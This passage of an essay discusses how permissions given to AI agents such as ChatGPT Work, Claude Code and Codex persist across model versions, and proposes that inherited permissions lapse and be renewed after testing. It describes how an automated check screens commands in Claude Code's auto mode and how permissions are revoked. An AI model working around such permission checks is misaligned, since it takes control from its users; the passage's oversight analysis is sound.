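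With other settings, silence counts as consent, as it does when presidents' lawyers rely on acquiescence. In company workspaces, ChatGPT Work was off on web and mobile for the first two weeks, then turned on automatically unless an administrator had objected. Withdrawing a permission can be harder than granting it, because a person with several roles keeps any permission that at least one of them allows. An administrator therefore has to switch it off in each of that person's roles that allows it.

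Claude Code's auto mode comes closest to *quo warranto*. It suspends standing rules broad enough to allow almost anything, and an automated check evaluates each command separately. The rules stay in the user's settings file, though, and apply again when the user leaves the mode.

None of these controls makes anyone justify each inherited permission when the model changes. A stricter system could record who granted each permission, why, and which version held the role at the time. A new version would start with only the harmless permissions, such as reading a public price list. The others would lapse unless someone renewed them, ideally after testing the new version on that kind of task.

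The main objection is that people would approve renewals without thinking, and the 97 per cent approval rate is a good reason to expect this. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so people seem to think harder about a few large decisions than about hundreds of small ones. Renewals would therefore probably work better as one short list at each change of version than as separate questions throughout the working day. August 2026 was a convenient time for Codex users to do such a review, because they had a month to find every task that named GPT-5.4.
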